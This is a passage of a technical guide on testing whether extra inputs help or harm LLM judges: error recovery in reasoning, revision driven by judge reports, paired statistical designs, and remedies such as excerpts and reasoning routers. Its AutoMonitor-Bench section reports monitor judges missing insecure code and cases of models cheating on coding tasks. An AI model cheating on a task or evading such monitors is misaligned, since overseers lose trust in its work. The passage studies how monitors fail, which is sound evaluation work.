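In their main experiment, they interrupted the reasoning of nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters. At five points in a correct trace, they inserted harmful or distracting text, such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model continued from there eight times. In most settings, a majority of the eight attempts reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Small models recovered less often, and early interruptions did more harm than late ones.

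This looks much more encouraging than Liao and colleagues' results, but von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved. Liao and colleagues used competition problems that even their best model usually failed. A model that can solve a problem has a good chance of noticing a step that doesn't fit. A judge's early mistake would then be most likely to survive on hard cases, where the verdict was already least certain.

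The effect of an error also depends on the model's size. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted errors into the reasoning of 13 models and found that wrong arithmetic reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60% but large models' accuracy by far less. Unnecessary extra steps reduced accuracy by no more than 6%, even in the smallest models. A false statement in a judge's own notes may therefore be more harmful than padding.

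Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seem to help models recover. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase a correct reasoning trace, the paraphrase kept the content but removed many of these expressions, and accuracy fell. Recovery also takes time, and some interruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

Models may not question their own text even when they know enough to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that many models correct an error when it comes from someone else but not when the same error is in their own output. This "blind spot" was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. But "Wait" prompts a model to reconsider whether or not anything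 is wrong, and in the overthinking experiments, adding it repeatedly led small models to abandon right answers.

Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will recover. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models reached the right answer after a detected failure two to three times as often as ordinary models. But on one of these tasks, a set of visual puzzles, they recovered only 23% of the time, and on a test of logical reading they recovered less often than ordinary models.

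### When a system acts on a wrong report

A judge's mistake can also grow after the judge has finished, when a model revises its work to address the judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 constraints in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses, and the original models revised them. The program then checked the revisions, so a language model's judging errors couldn't make a bad revision look good.

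In the worst condition, the judge saw only the response, not the instruction. After one round of revision based on its reports, the share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%, because the revisions fixed 90 constraints but broke 331. When the models were told to revise without a report, they fixed 98 and broke 56, which raised the share to 87%.

The judge's reports therefore didn't help the models fix more constraints, but led them to break about six times as many. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken constraints. The models broke the other 146, which the judge hadn't mentioned, while changing something else, so a false complaint can also damage parts of a response that the judge didn't criticize.

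Kumar and colleagues repeated the process for three rounds on 300 of the responses, and the judge read the revised versions each time.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of constraints met | 0.851 | 0.731 | 0.706 | 0.683 |

Most of the damage came in the first round, when the score fell by 12 points. It fell by another 2.5 and 2.3 points in the next two rounds. By comparison, models that were only told to revise each time ended at 0.899.

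This harm came from too little information. The judge couldn't know what the instruction required, so it invented requirements or guessed at them. When Kumar and colleagues showed it a random 63% of the constraints, one round of revision raised the share met by 4.2 points instead of lowering it by 12.0. Showing it all the constraints raised the share by 4.8 points. In a more realistic test, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints on format, length and wording, as might happen if a developer kept those in a separate set of instructions. The share still fell by 8 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead of Gemini, the share fell by 9.2 points when the judge saw only the responses and rose by 7.1 points when it saw the instructions.

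On other tasks, revision was risky even without a misleading report. When models were told only to revise their solutions to GSM8K arithmetic problems, they made 69 of 265 correct ones wrong, and the share of correct solutions fell by 19.3 points. When they also had reports from a judge that saw the solutions but not the problems, the share fell by only 3.7 points, probably in part because the models left a solution alone whenever the judge found no fault in it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check a response against it, but has nothing new to consult when it revisits finished arithmetic.

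## How can one test whether an extra input helps or harms?

A developer can have the same judge read the same items several times, changing only one part of what it reads and keeping the model, settings and instructions fixed. Kumar and colleagues kept their prompts byte-for-byte identical except for the block containing the source. Otherwise a change in wording could explain the result, as it could in their test of showing the judge the question.

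Each verdict should come from a fresh conversation, because earlier questions can disturb later answers. It also helps to run the different versions of the input in random order instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that if a provider updates the model partway through, the update affects all versions about equally.

### Five versions of the input

Suppose a search program attaches a long document to each answer. Comparing verdicts with and without the document shows whether it changes accuracy, but not why. A fuller test has five arms, or versions of the input:

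- no addition
- the real document
- placebo context, which is another item's document of the same kind and length
- neutral padding, which is meaningless text of the same length
- the relevant excerpt alone

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out if accuracy is the same |
|---|---|
| Padding and no addition | A longer input is enough to change accuracy |
| Placebo and padding | Any text that looks like a document changes accuracy |
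| Real document and placebo | The document's information about this item changes accuracy |
| Excerpt and real document | The text around the relevant part changes accuracy |

Suppose accuracy is 85% with no addition, 84% with padding, 76% with the placebo, 81% with the real document and 88% with the excerpt. The added length then lowers accuracy by one point, and irrelevant content lowers it by another eight. The document's information recovers five of those points, and the judge is most accurate when it gets that information in the excerpt, without the rest of the document. A developer who compared only the results with no addition and with the real document would conclude that the document was useless.

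The excerpt is shorter than the document, so its advantage could come from its length. Adding a condition in which the excerpt is padded to the document's length would show whether it does. Kumar and colleagues also tested the opposite condition, in which they removed the three source sentences nearest each claim and gave the judge the other 89% of the source. Recall fell only from 93% to 87%, but false complaints nearly tripled, so the missing sentences had mainly helped the judge recognize sound claims.

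A judge that treats the placebo as the source would be correct to flag claims the placebo doesn't support. To measure distraction alone, a developer should therefore describe the attached text in every arm's prompt as search results that may be irrelevant. Padding can also have its own effects, so the developer should use several different padding strings, as Zhang and colleagues did with their pseudo-words.

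A developer should also check that the experiment can detect an effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), a study of ways to make models run faster, included two shortcuts already known to reduce quality. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, although they were about twice as large as earlier measurements had predicted. For a judge, a suitable control is a note that gives the right verdict. If the note doesn't raise accuracy, the judge may be ignoring the part of the prompt that contains the extra input.

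Once the main arms show an effect, the developer can vary the amount of added text and its position, for example by putting the same excerpt at the start, middle and end of fixed-length padding. The effect of a short addition is a poor guide to the effect of a long one. When Zhang and colleagues put pseudo-words before exam questions, the changes that 10 tokens caused in GPT-5.4's accuracy on individual questions correlated at 0.59 with those from 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those from 10,000.

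### Items with a known right verdict

The test needs items whose correct verdict can be established without another language model. A program can check whether a response stays under a word limit or whether an arithmetic answer matches an answer key. For summaries, people can label each sentence as correct or incorrect, or a developer can take correct summaries and change one fact in some of them. Planted errors shouldn't be recognizable by their style, as the invented answers in HaluEval probably were.

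Using the judges' majority verdict as the truth, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff did for most of their exam answers, is risky here. If an added document misled most judges in the same way, the labels would contain the same error and the test would miss the harm. The judged answers should also come from a different developer's model than the judge. In their study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, and they suspect that this partly explains why Gemini 3.7 Flash was so lenient.

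### A worked example with 500 items

Suppose a judge reads 500 items once without the document and once with it.

| | Right with the document | Wrong with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 380 | 45 |
| Wrong without it | 25 | 50 |

Accuracy falls from 425/500, or 85%, to 405/500, or 81%. The 430 items with the same result in both arms contribute nothing to this difference, so McNemar's test uses only the other 70. If the document had no effect on overall accuracy, each of those 70 would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

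z = (45 − 25) / √(45 + 25) ≈ 2.39

which gives a p-value of about 0.02. Without a real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 50 experiments.

Software offers several versions of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the widely used exact test gave a false positive 2% of the time on average, which makes it too likely to miss real effects. The formula above sometimes had a false-positive rate over 5%, but never over 5.4%. The paper recommends a variant called mid-p, which stayed below 5% in every scenario and detected almost as many real effects as the formula. In this example, the formula and mid-p both give a p-value of 0.017 and the exact test gives 0.022, so the choice hardly matters. Kumar and colleagues used the exact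 test, so their significant results are somewhat conservative.

The size of the effect matters more than the p-value. The standard error of the difference is

√(45 + 25 − (45 − 25)²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.0166

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of −4 points, from about −7.3 to −0.7. The document could therefore be doing serious harm or almost none. (When disagreements are few, this simple interval is unreliable, and Newcombe's method for paired proportions is a better choice.)

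To plan a study, let π be the share of items on which the arms disagree and δ the difference in accuracy. The number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level is

n = (1.96√π + 0.84√(π − δ²))² / δ²

If the arms disagree on 14% of items (π = 0.14) and differ in accuracy by 4 points (δ = 0.04), the experiment needs about 680 items. With 500, the chance of detecting the effect is only about 67%, and the experiments that did detect it would tend to overestimate it. A 2-point effect would need about 2,700 items. If the arms disagreed on only 6% of items, about 290 would be enough for a 4-point effect. A small pilot can provide a rough value for π. Fagerland and colleagues provide a table of sample sizes but warn against using it for planning, because the numbers depend so heavily on the particular case.

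Pairing greatly reduces the number of items the test needs. If the two arms had used different sets of 500 items, the same accuracies would have given a p-value of 0.09, and the study would have needed about 1,380 items in each arm. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

These calculations treat the 500 items as independent, which they aren't if many come from the same article. Suppose they come from 100 articles with five claims each, and the changes within an article have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error then grows by about a third, and the p-value rises from 0.017 to about 0.07. A developer can account for this by resampling whole articles, much as Kumar and colleagues resampled whole answers instead of individual errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift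 in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

### Missed faults and false alarms

The overall result can hide a change in the kind of mistake the judge makes. Suppose half of the 500 items are faulty and the disagreements are split as follows.

| | Right in both arms | Right only without the document | Right only with it | Wrong in both |
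|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 faulty items | 170 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| 250 acceptable items | 210 | 5 | 20 | 15 |

Recall falls from 84% to 70%, and the false-positive rate falls from 14% to 8%. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.0001 for recall and about 0.003 for false positives, so the evidence for both changes is stronger than for the drop in accuracy. The document makes the judge more lenient but only slightly less able to tell the two kinds of item apart, since d′, the signal detection measure of that ability, falls from 2.07 to 1.93. Stricter instructions might undo much of the harm, which one could not infer from the accuracy figures alone.

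The effect on accuracy in real use depends on how common faults are. If 5% of real items are faulty, the document changes accuracy by

0.05 × (−14) + 0.95 × 6 = +5 points

Accuracy rises even though the judge misses nearly twice as many faults. Something similar happened to the judge of arithmetic answers, which accepted almost everything once it saw the reasoning. In this example, the document lowers accuracy only if more than 30% of items are faulty. A test set with equal numbers of faulty and acceptable items measures both error rates well, and the developer can then recalculate accuracy for the share of faulty items expected in use.

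### Flips and random variation

Now suppose the 70 disagreements split evenly, with 35 items right only without the document and 35 right only with it. Accuracy is 83% in both arms, even though 14% of the items changed between right and wrong.

The p-value is 1, but that doesn't prove that the document has no effect on accuracy. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies its comparisons as different, equivalent or undetermined. To call two arms equivalent, the developer must first choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then check that the whole 90% interval lies within that margin on either side of zero. Here the interval runs from about −2.8 to +2.8 points. The arms are equivalent if the margin is 3 points, the value *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses for success rates in robotics, but undetermined if it is 2.

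The 14% also doesn't prove that the document caused any flips, because a judge that samples its words at random can give different verdicts on identical input. The developer should therefore run each arm at least twice. Any differences between two runs of the same arm must be random, so they show how much disagreement to expect if the document has no effect.

For each item, let p be the judge's chance of a correct verdict without the document and q its chance with it. One run from each arm, without and with the document, differ in correctness with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs from the same arm differ with probability 2p(1 − p) without the document and 2q(1 − q) with it. Subtracting the average of the two same-arm probabilities from the probability of disagreement between arms leaves (p − q)², the squared change in the judge's chance of being correct. The following invented judges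 have the same disagreement between arms.

| | Erratic judge | Steady judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs without the document disagree | 12% | 2% |
| Two runs with the document disagree | 13% | 3% |
| Runs with and without it disagree | 14% | 14% |
| Excess between arms | 1.5% | 11.5% |

Most of the erratic judge's changes would have happened without the document. With 500 items and two runs per arm, an excess as small as 1.5 points could be due to chance. The steady judge's excess must come mostly from the document. It could mean that 11.5% of items went from always right to always wrong or the reverse, or that a larger share changed by less. More runs per item would distinguish these two possibilities.

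The two runs also show whether it is better to add more runs or more items. Averaging four runs in each arm would narrow the erratic judge's 95% interval for the change in accuracy from ±3.3 points to ±1.9. The steady judge's interval would narrow only to about ±3.1, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which items are in the test. The analysis should group repeated runs of the same item, because treating them as separate items would make the result look too certain.

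Making the model always choose its most probable next word removes much of the random variation, but it also changes the judge being tested. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing this setting just to reduce variance. If the judge will choose words this way in practice, repeated runs will provide little information, and the padding arm will give a better estimate of how many verdicts change for no good reason.

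Zhang and colleagues estimated random variation by drawing simulated "with" and "without" groups 1,000 times from the answers they had collected without pseudo-words. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's average change per question was 6.7 points, of which chance accounted for 2.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5's average change was 4.2 points, of which chance accounted for 2.8.

Selecting the items with the largest drops also exaggerates the harm to the worst-affected items, because those drops are partly due to chance. GPT-5.4's accuracy appeared to fall by 36.8 points on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions. When Zhang and colleagues used half of the runs to choose the questions and the other half to measure the loss, it was 29.0 points.

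### Hard items and weak judges

An average can hide harm that affects only difficult items, so it is worth reporting easy and hard items separately. But the developer must not sort them by the results under test. In the original example, the judge got 425 items right and 75 wrong without the document. With the document, it got 45 of those 425 wrong and 25 of those 75 right. Sorting the items this way makes the document appear to harm easy items and help hard ones, but two runs of the same arm would produce a similar pattern, because accuracy can only fall from 100% in the first group and rise from 0% in the second.

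Separate runs, another model or human error rates can give a fair measure of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty about a question correlated with the size of the change at 0.66 when they measured both from the same runs, but at only 0.21 when they used separate runs.

The test should also include a weaker and a stronger judge if the developer might use either, because the same reasoning trace can make one judge too lenient and another too strict. A common mistake is to judge whether the effects differ by comparing their p-values. Suppose the document lowers the weak judge's accuracy by 4 points (p = 0.02) and the strong judge's by 2 points (p = 0.2). If each effect has a standard error of about 1.7 and their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the 2-point difference between the effects is roughly −2.6 to +6.6, so these results don't show that the document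 affects the strong judge less.

### How many times to look

Every additional comparison is another chance of a false positive. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 64%. The five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, and breaking the results down by difficulty or judge adds more.

Holm's method is a simple correction for making several comparisons. With four comparisons, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05/4, or 0.0125, the next smallest no higher than 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The worked example's p-value of 0.017 would fail if it were the smallest of four. The software library in *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections to every comparison the developer ran, not only those that looked interesting. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* names one main comparison,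 reports it without correction, and applies Holm's method within groups of the others. A developer who mainly wants to know whether the document changes accuracy could make that the main comparison and treat the others the same way.

Kumar and colleagues examined 22 subgroups without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a single striking subgroup would be weak evidence. Their main subgroup finding doesn't depend on one, since the source improved balanced accuracy in all eleven parts of LLM-AggreFact.

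Testing the results before the experiment is complete also raises the chance of a false positive. If a developer tests after every 100 items and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive over five tests is about 14%. The easiest solution is to fix the number of items in advance and test once. If early stopping matters, requiring a p-value below 0.01 at each of the five tests keeps the total risk below 5%. Before the first run, the developer should also write down the main comparison, the margin for equivalence and the rules for excluding items, preferably in a public, dated record.

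### Errors in the scoring step

When a judge writes free text, a scorer has to decide whether each complaint refers to a known fault. A scorer that is equally unreliable in every condition usually makes a real difference look smaller, but one whose reliability varies between conditions can create a difference or reverse one. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the two ways of matching complaints to marked errors agreed on 94% of errors when the judge had the source but only 70% when it didn't, and they gave different answers on whether the source raised recall at all. The evidence that a reference summary alone increased false positives also depended on the method, with a p-value of 0.13 for one and 0.047 for the other.

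They checked their main scorer by pairing each review with an error from a different item. It wrongly accepted none of 298 such pairs from the news summaries and 3 of 300 from RAGTruth, so it wasn't accepting just any complaint. A second model then rescored the genuine pairs. On the news summaries, its scores put the judge's recall about 20 points lower in both arms, so the comparison between them hardly changed. No person checked the decisions, however, so mistakes shared by both models could have gone unnoticed.

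A developer can do better with little effort, because the difference in accuracy depends only on the items where the two arms disagree. In the worked example, a person would have to read only 70 items, preferably without knowing which verdict came from which arm. Some of these items will have a wrong label, and correcting it changes which arm was right. The developer still needs to check a random sample of the remaining items to catch errors that the scorer made in both arms.

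### Testing longer deliberation

To test whether a judge thinks for too long, the developer should set the amount of reasoning, because a judge's naturally long attempts come mostly from harder items. Ideally, the judge reads every item at every setting, and the paired analysis works as before. If that costs too much, the developer can randomly assign each item to one setting.

The analysis must then group verdicts by assigned setting, because grouping them by the length the judge actually wrote would bring back the difficulty problem. The developer should still record the lengths, because settings with the same name produce different lengths in different models. At high effort on MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 486 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b wrote 2,041. Comparing two settings can't reveal much if the judge writes nearly the same amount at both. The developer should also keep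 a separate count of verdicts that are missing because the judge reached its limit.

Adding a document can change how long a judge reasons. With 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words in front of the question, gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning length at high effort fell from 2,041 tokens to 1,631. Any effect of an added input on a reasoning judge may therefore come partly from a change in reasoning length. Comparing the document's effect at several assigned effort settings helps to show how large that part is.

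A placebo control can also be used to test deliberation. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to restate a long document before judging a summary of it, which lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665. In a control arm, the judge wrote about the same amount but restated the scoring rules instead, and its balanced accuracy was about 0.02 lower still, a gap that could be due to chance. The control suggests that the judge did worse because it had to write something else before giving its verdict, rather than because of mistakes in the restated document.

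## How can a judge be given what it needs without the harm?

When an added document makes a judge less accurate, the developer can often keep most of the document's benefit by attaching only part of it or by changing what the judge has to do with it.

### Attaching only the relevant excerpt

Kumar and colleagues gave one judge the same source material in five forms. The judge read 166 RAGTruth answers, 33 of them error-free, and with every form it also had the question and a list of requirements.

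| Form of the source | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything except those sentences | 87.0% | nearly three times as many as with the whole source |
| Whole source, numbered, with a citation for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| A map of claims and evidence, written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

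The nearest sentences made up 11% of the source and preserved 98% of the judge's recall. False complaints rose from about 111 to 123 across the 33 error-free answers, a rise that could be due to chance in a single run. The excerpt did little harm, but it didn't make the judge more accurate. RAGTruth questions come with only three passages, so there was little irrelevant text to remove.

Kumar and colleagues found no improvement when they gave the judge preselected evidence for summaries of long documents, where there should be more room for improvement. Balanced accuracy went from 0.692 to 0.680. The interval around that change runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 4, so a modest benefit remains possible.

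The map in the last row came from a small entailment model, which checks whether one statement follows from another. Used alone as a judge on 390 RAGTruth answers, the entailment model found about as many errors as the language model and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But when the language model was given the map, it flagged far too much. The entailment model also has a serious weakness in that it treats paraphrase as unsupported. In another test, it flagged 92% of the correct summaries.

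Any filter can drop the passage that shows whether a claim is right. If that passage supported a sound claim, the judge is likely to raise a false alarm. If it contradicted a faulty claim, the judge may still flag the claim as unsupported, which would explain why removing the nearest sentences increased false complaints much more than missed errors. Filtering is more dangerous when the claim is about what a source lacks. The assistant that said it couldn't determine the cost of a second floor was wrong because one passage gave a price. An excerpt without that passage would have seemed to confirm the reply.

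Whether a filter is worth using depends on how often it keeps the decisive passage. Let k be that share, a the judge's accuracy with the whole source, a₁ its accuracy with an excerpt that contains the passage, and a₀ its accuracy with one that doesn't. The excerpt is better on average when

k > (a − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

Suppose a judge is 80% accurate with the full text, 88% with an excerpt that keeps the decisive passage, and 60% with an excerpt that drops it. To match the full text, the filter must keep the passage at least 71% of the time. The filter has to be very reliable when the surrounding text does little harm. If a good excerpt raised accuracy only to 82%, the filter would have to keep the passage 91% of the time.

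To measure k, a developer can have people mark the decisive sentences for a sample of claims and count how many of them the filter keeps. It is best to count sound and faulty claims separately, because losing the passage leads to a different mistake for each. A quicker check is to run the judge once with the excerpt and once with the whole source, then have a person read only the claims on which the verdict changes. This check misses claims that the judge gets wrong both times.

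A developer could also give the judge the excerpt first and show it the whole source only when the judge flags a claim. This should remove many of the false alarms that occur because the excerpt left out supporting text, but it requires a second reading. It wouldn't catch faults that the judge missed the first time.

### Reciting the evidence first

A model can also make its own excerpt. Du and colleagues ask it to copy out everything relevant to the problem from a long input. They then start a new conversation containing only the problem and the copied text, so the model solves a short task instead of a long one.

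They tried this with Mistral-7B on school arithmetic problems, with essays as filler.

| Tokens of filler | Solved directly | Solved after reciting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Reciting raised accuracy by 31 points on the longest inputs. About 6 of those points may have nothing to do with shortening the input, because reciting also raised accuracy by about 6 points when there was no filler to remove.

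GPT-4o gained less from reciting. On two sets of questions about collections of documents, reciting raised its accuracy by 0 to 4 points, and the gain didn't grow steadily with input length. GPT-4o had lost little accuracy on long inputs, so it had less to recover.

The method fails if the model copies the wrong text. Du and colleagues left open models out of the document tests because they failed to find the evidence, which made them less accurate with the method than without it. Small judges may therefore be the least able to shorten their input safely, even though they would benefit most from doing so.

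In these experiments, models solved problems rather than judged solutions. A judge could use the same two steps: copy the sentences relevant to a claim, then judge the claim from those sentences alone. A program can check that each copied sentence appears in the document. This check catches invented evidence but not omitted evidence, so the developer still needs to measure k.

Kumar and colleagues ran the closest test of the two-step method with a judge. They had the judge restate a long document first, which made it less accurate even though the restatements were mostly faithful. Restating made almost no difference on short question-answering material. This doesn't refute the two-step method, because the judge restated the document in general instead of copying the relevant parts. The original also apparently stayed in its input, so the judge had more to read before its verdict, whereas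 the method of Du and colleagues leaves the model with less.

### Requiring a citation for each complaint

The citation requirement in the first table lowered recall by only half a point, and it lets a person reviewing the complaints go straight to the cited sentence. But the drop in false complaints was about 16 in one run, and the numbering may have helped as much as the citations.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that asking a judge for evidence can increase false alarms. The test has 1,505 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response contains misbehaviour, such as insecure code or a wrong answer adopted from the user, and the other is acceptable. With the first prompt, the judge only had to say whether it detected misbehaviour. With the second, it also had to name the kind of misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote the offending text. The table shows results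 for four judges, with balanced accuracy calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | Misbehaviour missed, without → with evidence | Acceptable responses flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% → 25% | 32% → 50% | 0.66 → 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% → 13% | 41% → 53% | 0.71 → 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% → 7% | 36% → 58% | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% → 20% | 39% → 36% | 0.66 → 0.72 |

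All four judges missed less, but three of them flagged many more acceptable responses and became less accurate overall. Only Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking judges for evidence encourages them to read too much into text that is easy to quote.

A likely reason the two studies disagree is the kind of evidence the judge had to provide. Kumar and colleagues required a sentence from the source, which the judge might fail to find if its complaint is baseless. Yang and colleagues required a quotation from the response under review, which the judge can always find, however weak its complaint. The choice of judge can't explain the disagreement, since both studies used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

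The prompts also differed in other ways. In the first study, the judge listed faults whether or not it had to cite anything. In the second, asking for evidence changed the task from answering a yes-or-no question to searching for several kinds of misbehaviour, and a single finding was enough to flag the response. The first judge also had a list of requirements, while the second had to look for anything that "could degrade safety or reliability".

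Finally, the studies counted false alarms differently. A judge that makes three baseless complaints about an acceptable answer instead of four has improved by the first study's measure, but it has still flagged the answer. A fair test would compare citations to the source with quotations from the response, while keeping the list format and the definition of a fault the same.

### Stating the requirements

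Telling a judge what an answer must do gives it less reason to fault the answer for anything else. For the second-floor question, the requirements might be to report any price in the passages and add none from elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues tested this with every combination of three inputs: the question, the source and the requirements.

They summarized each input's effect with its Shapley value, the average change that the input makes over all the orders in which one could add the three. Let v be the number of false complaints per error-free answer with a given set of inputs. For the requirements T, with the question Q and the source S, the value is

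⅓[v(T) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QT) − v(Q)] + ⅙[v(ST) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(QST) − v(QS)]

The requirements had an average effect of −3.59, the largest reduction from any of the three inputs. Half the weight in this average falls on prompts without the source, so it doesn't show how much the requirements would help a developer who already supplies the source. A rough comparison suggests they may still help. The judge made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer in a separate run with the source but no requirements, against 3.36 with the source, the question and the requirements, though the two runs used different sets of answers.

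The requirements raised recall by 1.5 points when the judge had the source but lowered it by 10.7 points when the source was missing, so they didn't replace the source. A judge that can't check an answer against its source finds some errors by chance, because it flags so much, and the requirements probably suppressed some of those correct flags.

Fewer false complaints don't always lead to better revisions. In another experiment, models could revise 300 responses after reading a judge's report. Kumar and colleagues changed the judge's question from whether a response was good to whether it satisfied every constraint in the instruction. The share of satisfied constraints that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 55% to 41%, and the models revised 228 responses instead of 275, but the revised work was no better. A judge that is wrong that often still gives a model many reasons to spoil correct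 work.

Sometimes a developer can't give the judge the missing material, for instance because it is confidential. Acting on fewer of the judge's complaints then reduces the damage. The share of constraints met fell by 10.1 points when models acted on every complaint from a judge that saw only the responses, and by 3.8 points when they acted only on its most severe complaint about each response. Because the share still fell, it would have been better not to act on any of the complaints.

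### Reasoning only where it pays

Reasoning helps a judge most in mathematics and coding, and can make it less accurate elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues compared small Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning, and built a router called RACER, a small model that reads each case and decides whether the judge should reason.

To train the router, the researchers ran the judge with and without reasoning on about 40,000 pairs of responses and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router receives a numerical summary of the prompt and the two responses. It learns to maximize the share of right verdicts while keeping average token use within a limit C, where 1 is the token use of judging without reasoning.

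The training procedure turns the budget into a price λ for each unit of cost. Leaving aside a term that adds some randomness, the router chooses reasoning when

expected gain in accuracy > λ × extra cost

If each extra unit of budget must add more than 2 percentage points of accuracy, and reasoning uses 4 extra units, the router selects reasoning only where the predicted gain is more than 8 points. A smaller budget raises the required gain per unit.

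A router trained on one mix of cases may overspend on another. RACER therefore trains its router for a worse mix than the one in its data, giving more weight to expensive cases and to cases the judge gets wrong. For a case with cost c, the weight in the cost calculation is proportional to exp((c − c̄)/τ), where c̄ is the average cost and a smaller τ shifts more weight to expensive cases. Suppose three cases cost 2, 4 and 12 units, and τ is 4. Their weights are then 7%, 11% and 82%, so RACER trains the router as if the average cost were 10.4 units instead of 6.

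On new cases of the kinds it had trained on, RACER matched and often exceeded the accuracy of a judge that always reasoned, at about half the cost. It can be more accurate because reasoning sometimes leads a judge to a wrong verdict when it would have answered correctly without it. On three other test collections, RACER did better than a method that picked the same number of cases for reasoning at random.

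Its lead over three earlier routers was small. With a budget of 4, the judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% accuracy, 0.6 to 1.1 points above the best competitor. For the smallest and largest judges, that competitor also used slightly less of the budget. In a separate test of the 4B judge, raising the budget from 2 to 3 added 1.2 points of accuracy, but raising it to 4 added nothing more.

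Caution about cost can reduce accuracy. When the new cases cost more than the training cases, the version of RACER that guarded only against overspending stayed within its budget but was less accurate than the version with no safeguard. Zhang and colleagues also warn that too much pessimism leads the router to use reasoning too rarely.

A router like this makes sense for a developer with many labelled cases and a large volume of judging. Others could start with a simple rule, such as having the judge reason about mathematics and code but not safety, and check whether a trained router improves on it. Routing also adds less for larger judges, which are already more accurate without reasoning.

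### Making the judge harder to distract

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge that some of its input may be irrelevant. In their 2023 study of arithmetic problems, Shi and colleagues found that telling models to ignore irrelevant information made them more accurate. Any developer can add such an instruction in one sentence, but the models in the study are now old, and they were solving problems rather than judging answers.

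Results from recent judges suggest that such instructions may have a limited effect. The evidence prompt in *AutoMonitor-Bench* told judges to be conservative, not to speculate, and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient, but false alarms still rose for three of the four judges. In the study by Lee and colleagues, stronger instructions to follow a reference answer reduced GPT-4o's errors but left most of them. An instruction to ignore irrelevant text could also make a judge ignore the decisive passage, so a developer should test it with relevant documents as well as distractors.

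Training can address the problem more directly. In 2024, Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer questions using a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. They reported that 1,000 examples were enough to make the model robust to irrelevant passages while preserving its ability to use relevant ones. The mixture matters because a model trained only on irrelevant passages could learn to ignore every passage.

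A judge trained this way may also learn to handle only the kinds of examples it saw. Yang and colleagues found this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to recognize misbehaviour. After training on insecure code, it missed none of the insecure code in the test, down from 59% before training, and wrongly flagged only 3% of the secure code. But it missed 86% of the cases in which a model cheated on a coding task, up from 49% before training. When the judge was trained on all the available data, more than 150,000 examples, it still missed 70% of these cases. These experiments didn't involve distractors, but they show why a developer should test a trained judge on kinds of irrelevant text that were not in its training data.

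In tests by Kukreja and colleagues, masking the added text from a few attention heads restored over half of the lost accuracy. This is the least practical of these remedies because it requires access to the model's internals. The choice of heads also matters. In another test, the researchers replaced the outputs of a large group of middle-layer heads with what those heads would have produced without the added text. This recovered 41% to 90% of the lost support for the right answer, but when the added text was useful, it removed 45% to 87% of the benefit. Even the selective mask requires someone to identify the irrelevant text first, and a developer who can do that could delete the text instead.
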